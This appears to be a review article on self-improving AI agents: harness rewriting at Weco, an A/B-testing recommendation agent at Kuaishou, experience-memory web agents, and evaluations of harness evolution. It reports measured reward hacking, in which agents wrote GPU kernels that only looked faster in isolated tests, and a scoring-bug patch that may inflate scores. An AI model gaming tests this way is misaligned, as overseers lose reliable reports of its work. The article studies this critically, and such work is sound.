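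The agent under revision does research tasks such as training a small model, improving an algorithm for a programming contest, or writing a better harness. It sees a public score for each solution it tries and works until it has spent a fixed amount of money. The system then scores its final solution on hidden data. A second agent, built by Weco's staff, reads the results and proposes a rewrite of the first agent's code. The system keeps the rewrite only if it raises the average hidden score.

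In eight days, the second agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. Hiding the deciding score seems to have helped, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran properly had beaten the current version on the public score.

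The hidden data were still used for selection, so the rise to 0.778 may be partly luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks. ALE-Bench consists of programming contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of problems from machine-learning research. In WeatherBench 2, the agent improves a weather model, a kind of task it hadn't worked on during the rewriting. The table gives average scores with standard errors, and higher scores are better.

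| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| After five accepted rewrites | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| After all seven | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Built by Weco's staff | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

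The final agent is better than the original on all four benchmarks, and most of the differences are too large to be due to chance. This is some of the strongest evidence that an agent can improve by testing changes to its harness. Each agent had the same limit on spending or steps, so the gains don't come simply from a larger budget. Some of the gains also carried over to other models. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final agent's code, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the original code. On MLE-Bench, the new code made no clear difference for Claude Fable 5.

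The lead over the human-built agent is less impressive. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, it is small enough to be due to chance. It is large on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent was a weak baseline there, scoring slightly below the original. Most of the progress came from the first five rewrites, and the last two clearly improved results only on ALE-Bench.

The final code contains some ideas that developers might have chosen themselves. The original agent always refined its best solution so far. The final one uses UCB to choose among five general approaches, such as cautious changes or a complete rewrite, and regularly tries a different approach on its best solution. It also replaces the full history in its prompts with a short summary, making the prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Other parts do nothing, such as a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score.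 When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the agent's decisions, they found that the rule had never changed any of them. A rewrite of the agent's code can include several changes, which the system accepts or rejects together.

For one of the tasks, a fault in the scoring program made every test case fail whenever a single one did, and the final agent's code includes a patch for this. The patch looks like a legitimate repair, but part of the rise in the hidden score could come from it instead of from better research. The outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

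Srikanth and colleagues also report less reward hacking. They had the agents speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips, and then used them to train real models. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it was faster in the isolated test but lost more than half its speed-up, or crashed, during training. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% after five rewrites and 32% after seven.

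This is a fall from 21 cases to 12 among only 38 combinations of kernel and model. If the cases were independent, the fall would be about twice the standard error, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The measure is also crude, because a kernel can lose its advantage in training without any attempt to cheat, and an agent that produces no speed-up never counts as a hacker. Nobody knows which of the rewrites was responsible.

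It is still unclear whether improved agents are better at improving agents. Throughout the eight days, the human-built agent did the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues later gave that job to the agent with five accepted rewrites and compared it with the human-built one, in three runs each. Both started from the same code and had 50 steps. The hidden score ended at 0.780 when the improved agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the human-built one did. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to draw a definite conclusion from this. More runs would have been too expensive.

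### Strategies tested on real customers

*A/B Agent* describes a recommendation agent used at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The agent draws on records of earlier experiments to design a strategy, then tests it on 10% of the traffic, with a control group of the same size, before designing the next one. People check each proposal for risks to the system but don't change the proposals.

The main measure is the total value of sales. The table compares five successive strategies with the final result of the company's experts.

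| Strategy | Days | Change in sales | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, first | 1 | +1.1% | −3.4% to +5.6% |
| Agent, second | 1 | +2.6% | +0.2% to +4.9% |
| Agent, third | 2 | +2.9% | +0.4% to +5.4% |
| Agent, fourth | 2 | +3.3% | +1.4% to +5.1% |
| Agent, fifth | 2 | +4.8% | +2.4% to +7.3% |
| Experts, final | 14 (ten rounds) | +2.7% | −0.2% to +5.6% |

The data support the claim that the agent's strategies as a group increased sales, but they don't establish that the strategies improved from round to round. The measured effects rise with every round, but if these are the usual 95% intervals, differences at least this large would occur by chance more than half of the time even if all five strategies had the same effect of about 3.2%. The lead over the experts is 2.15 percentage points, with an interval from about −1.6 to +5.9, and the two strategies weren't tested directly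 against each other.

The results are also doubtful because the tests lasted only one or two days. People may shop differently at weekends, or react to a change only because it is new. The headline figure of 4.8% is the highest of five, so it is probably too high.

Some of the extra sales may have come from elsewhere on the platform. With the fifth strategy, sales across the whole platform rose by 0.19%, with an interval from −0.38% to +0.76%. The paper reports positive changes in all four measures meant to detect harm, but every interval includes zero.

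It isn't clear how much the agent gained from its own experience. In an offline test, another model scored its proposals in three successive periods. The average number of stored experiences rose from 70 to 576, but the scores barely changed (8.3, 8.3 and 8.4 out of 10). According to the paper, the tasks differed between periods. Removing all stored experiences lowered the score from 8.1 to 6.4, so having some seems to help much more than increasing their number eightfold.

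### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

Most studies of web agents that learn from experience report a single run through the tasks in a single order. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory with three runs per condition and, on two of the three benchmarks, two additional random task orders. The agents used GPT-5-mini and were told the correct outcome after each task.

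On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Agent Workflow Memory lowered it from 54.8% to 54.1%. In its original study, which used an older model, ReasoningBank raised the success rate on most of the same tasks by about 7 points, from 46.7% to 53.9%. The newer agent does better than that without any memory, so some lessons that helped earlier agents may be things that newer models already do.

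The success rate also varied more between runs when the agents had a memory. On the 180 tasks about GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. The standard deviation increased in 17 of 24 comparisons, and by more than half in 11 of them. But standard deviations from three runs are very noisy, and about seven of the 24 would increase by more than half even if memory made no difference. The evidence is better for ReasoningBank alone, where the variation increased in 10 of 12 groups of tasks.

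The order of the tasks had a larger effect. WebArena's usual order begins with easy tasks, and the agent without memory solves about 75% of the early ones but less than 40% of those after the first 150. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank went from a gain of 1.5 points to an average loss of 4.5. In one random order, Agent Workflow Memory fell to 49.1%. Real customers don't send their easy requests first, so the results in the usual order are probably too optimistic.

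Some of the lessons help explain the losses. ReasoningBank's lessons often recommended fetching data through a website's programming interface, but the agent could only use a browser. The model that wrote the lessons didn't have this information. Ye and colleagues gave it a clearer description of the environment, feedback from the website and the criteria for success, which recovered 31% of the loss, but the rest remains unexplained.

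Task order can even change which method performs best. In an experiment in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, agents learned from the same five episodes in three orders. SkillOpt came first in the original order, another method called SkillBoost in the reverse order, and a simpler memory in the third.

### The same compute, spent on more attempts

An agent that searches for a better harness runs its tasks many times. It could instead use those runs to try each task several times and submit the best answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two uses of the same budget on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts per task, and averaged the results over three models and two runs.

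| Method | Success without test results | Success with test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, choosing one | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Improving one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Improving the harness separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

When the model had no test results and could only judge its own work, choosing the best of the five separate attempts still worked better than revising the harness. With GPT-5.4, the revised harness scored nearly 6 points lower than the original.

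The second column is less fair to the improved harness because an agent with test results can submit whichever of its five attempts passed, which requires a test for every new task. An improved harness needs tests only during development, and afterwards it needs only one attempt per task. But even when a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed, improving one harness solved 79.0% of the tasks, compared with 82.0% for five plain attempts. Wang and colleagues also found that the improved harnesses helped little on tasks that weren't used to develop them.

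The results were better in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual games, adapting the harness to each game led to scores 80% higher than using the same budget to revise successive attempts. On another set of games, the improvement was 11%. As in Learn2Play Bench, the agent can't know the rules beforehand and gets detailed feedback as it plays, so it has much more to learn than in a familiar programming task.

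*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) tries to divide the gains from improved harnesses by cause. It covers 11 models and three methods on maths, coding, creative and agent tasks. In 21 combinations, the score on the tasks used for the search rose significantly. On average, 54% of this gain came from overfitting, meaning changes that suited only that benchmark, and 14% from using more compute on each task, leaving at most 32% that could be a general improvement. In 14 of the 21 combinations, overfitting and extra compute together explained more than half of the gain.

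Published studies often make it hard to separate these causes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined the evidence in studies of AI systems that improve themselves. At least 90% of the studies used some held-out data in their evaluation, but only 45% to 60%, depending on the group, used data that had played no part in selection. These figures involve a good deal of judgement. When the audit checked a sample of its classifications, two readings agreed on this question in only 67% of cases, and in the same share of cases on whether a study had compared its system with an alternative that had the same budget.
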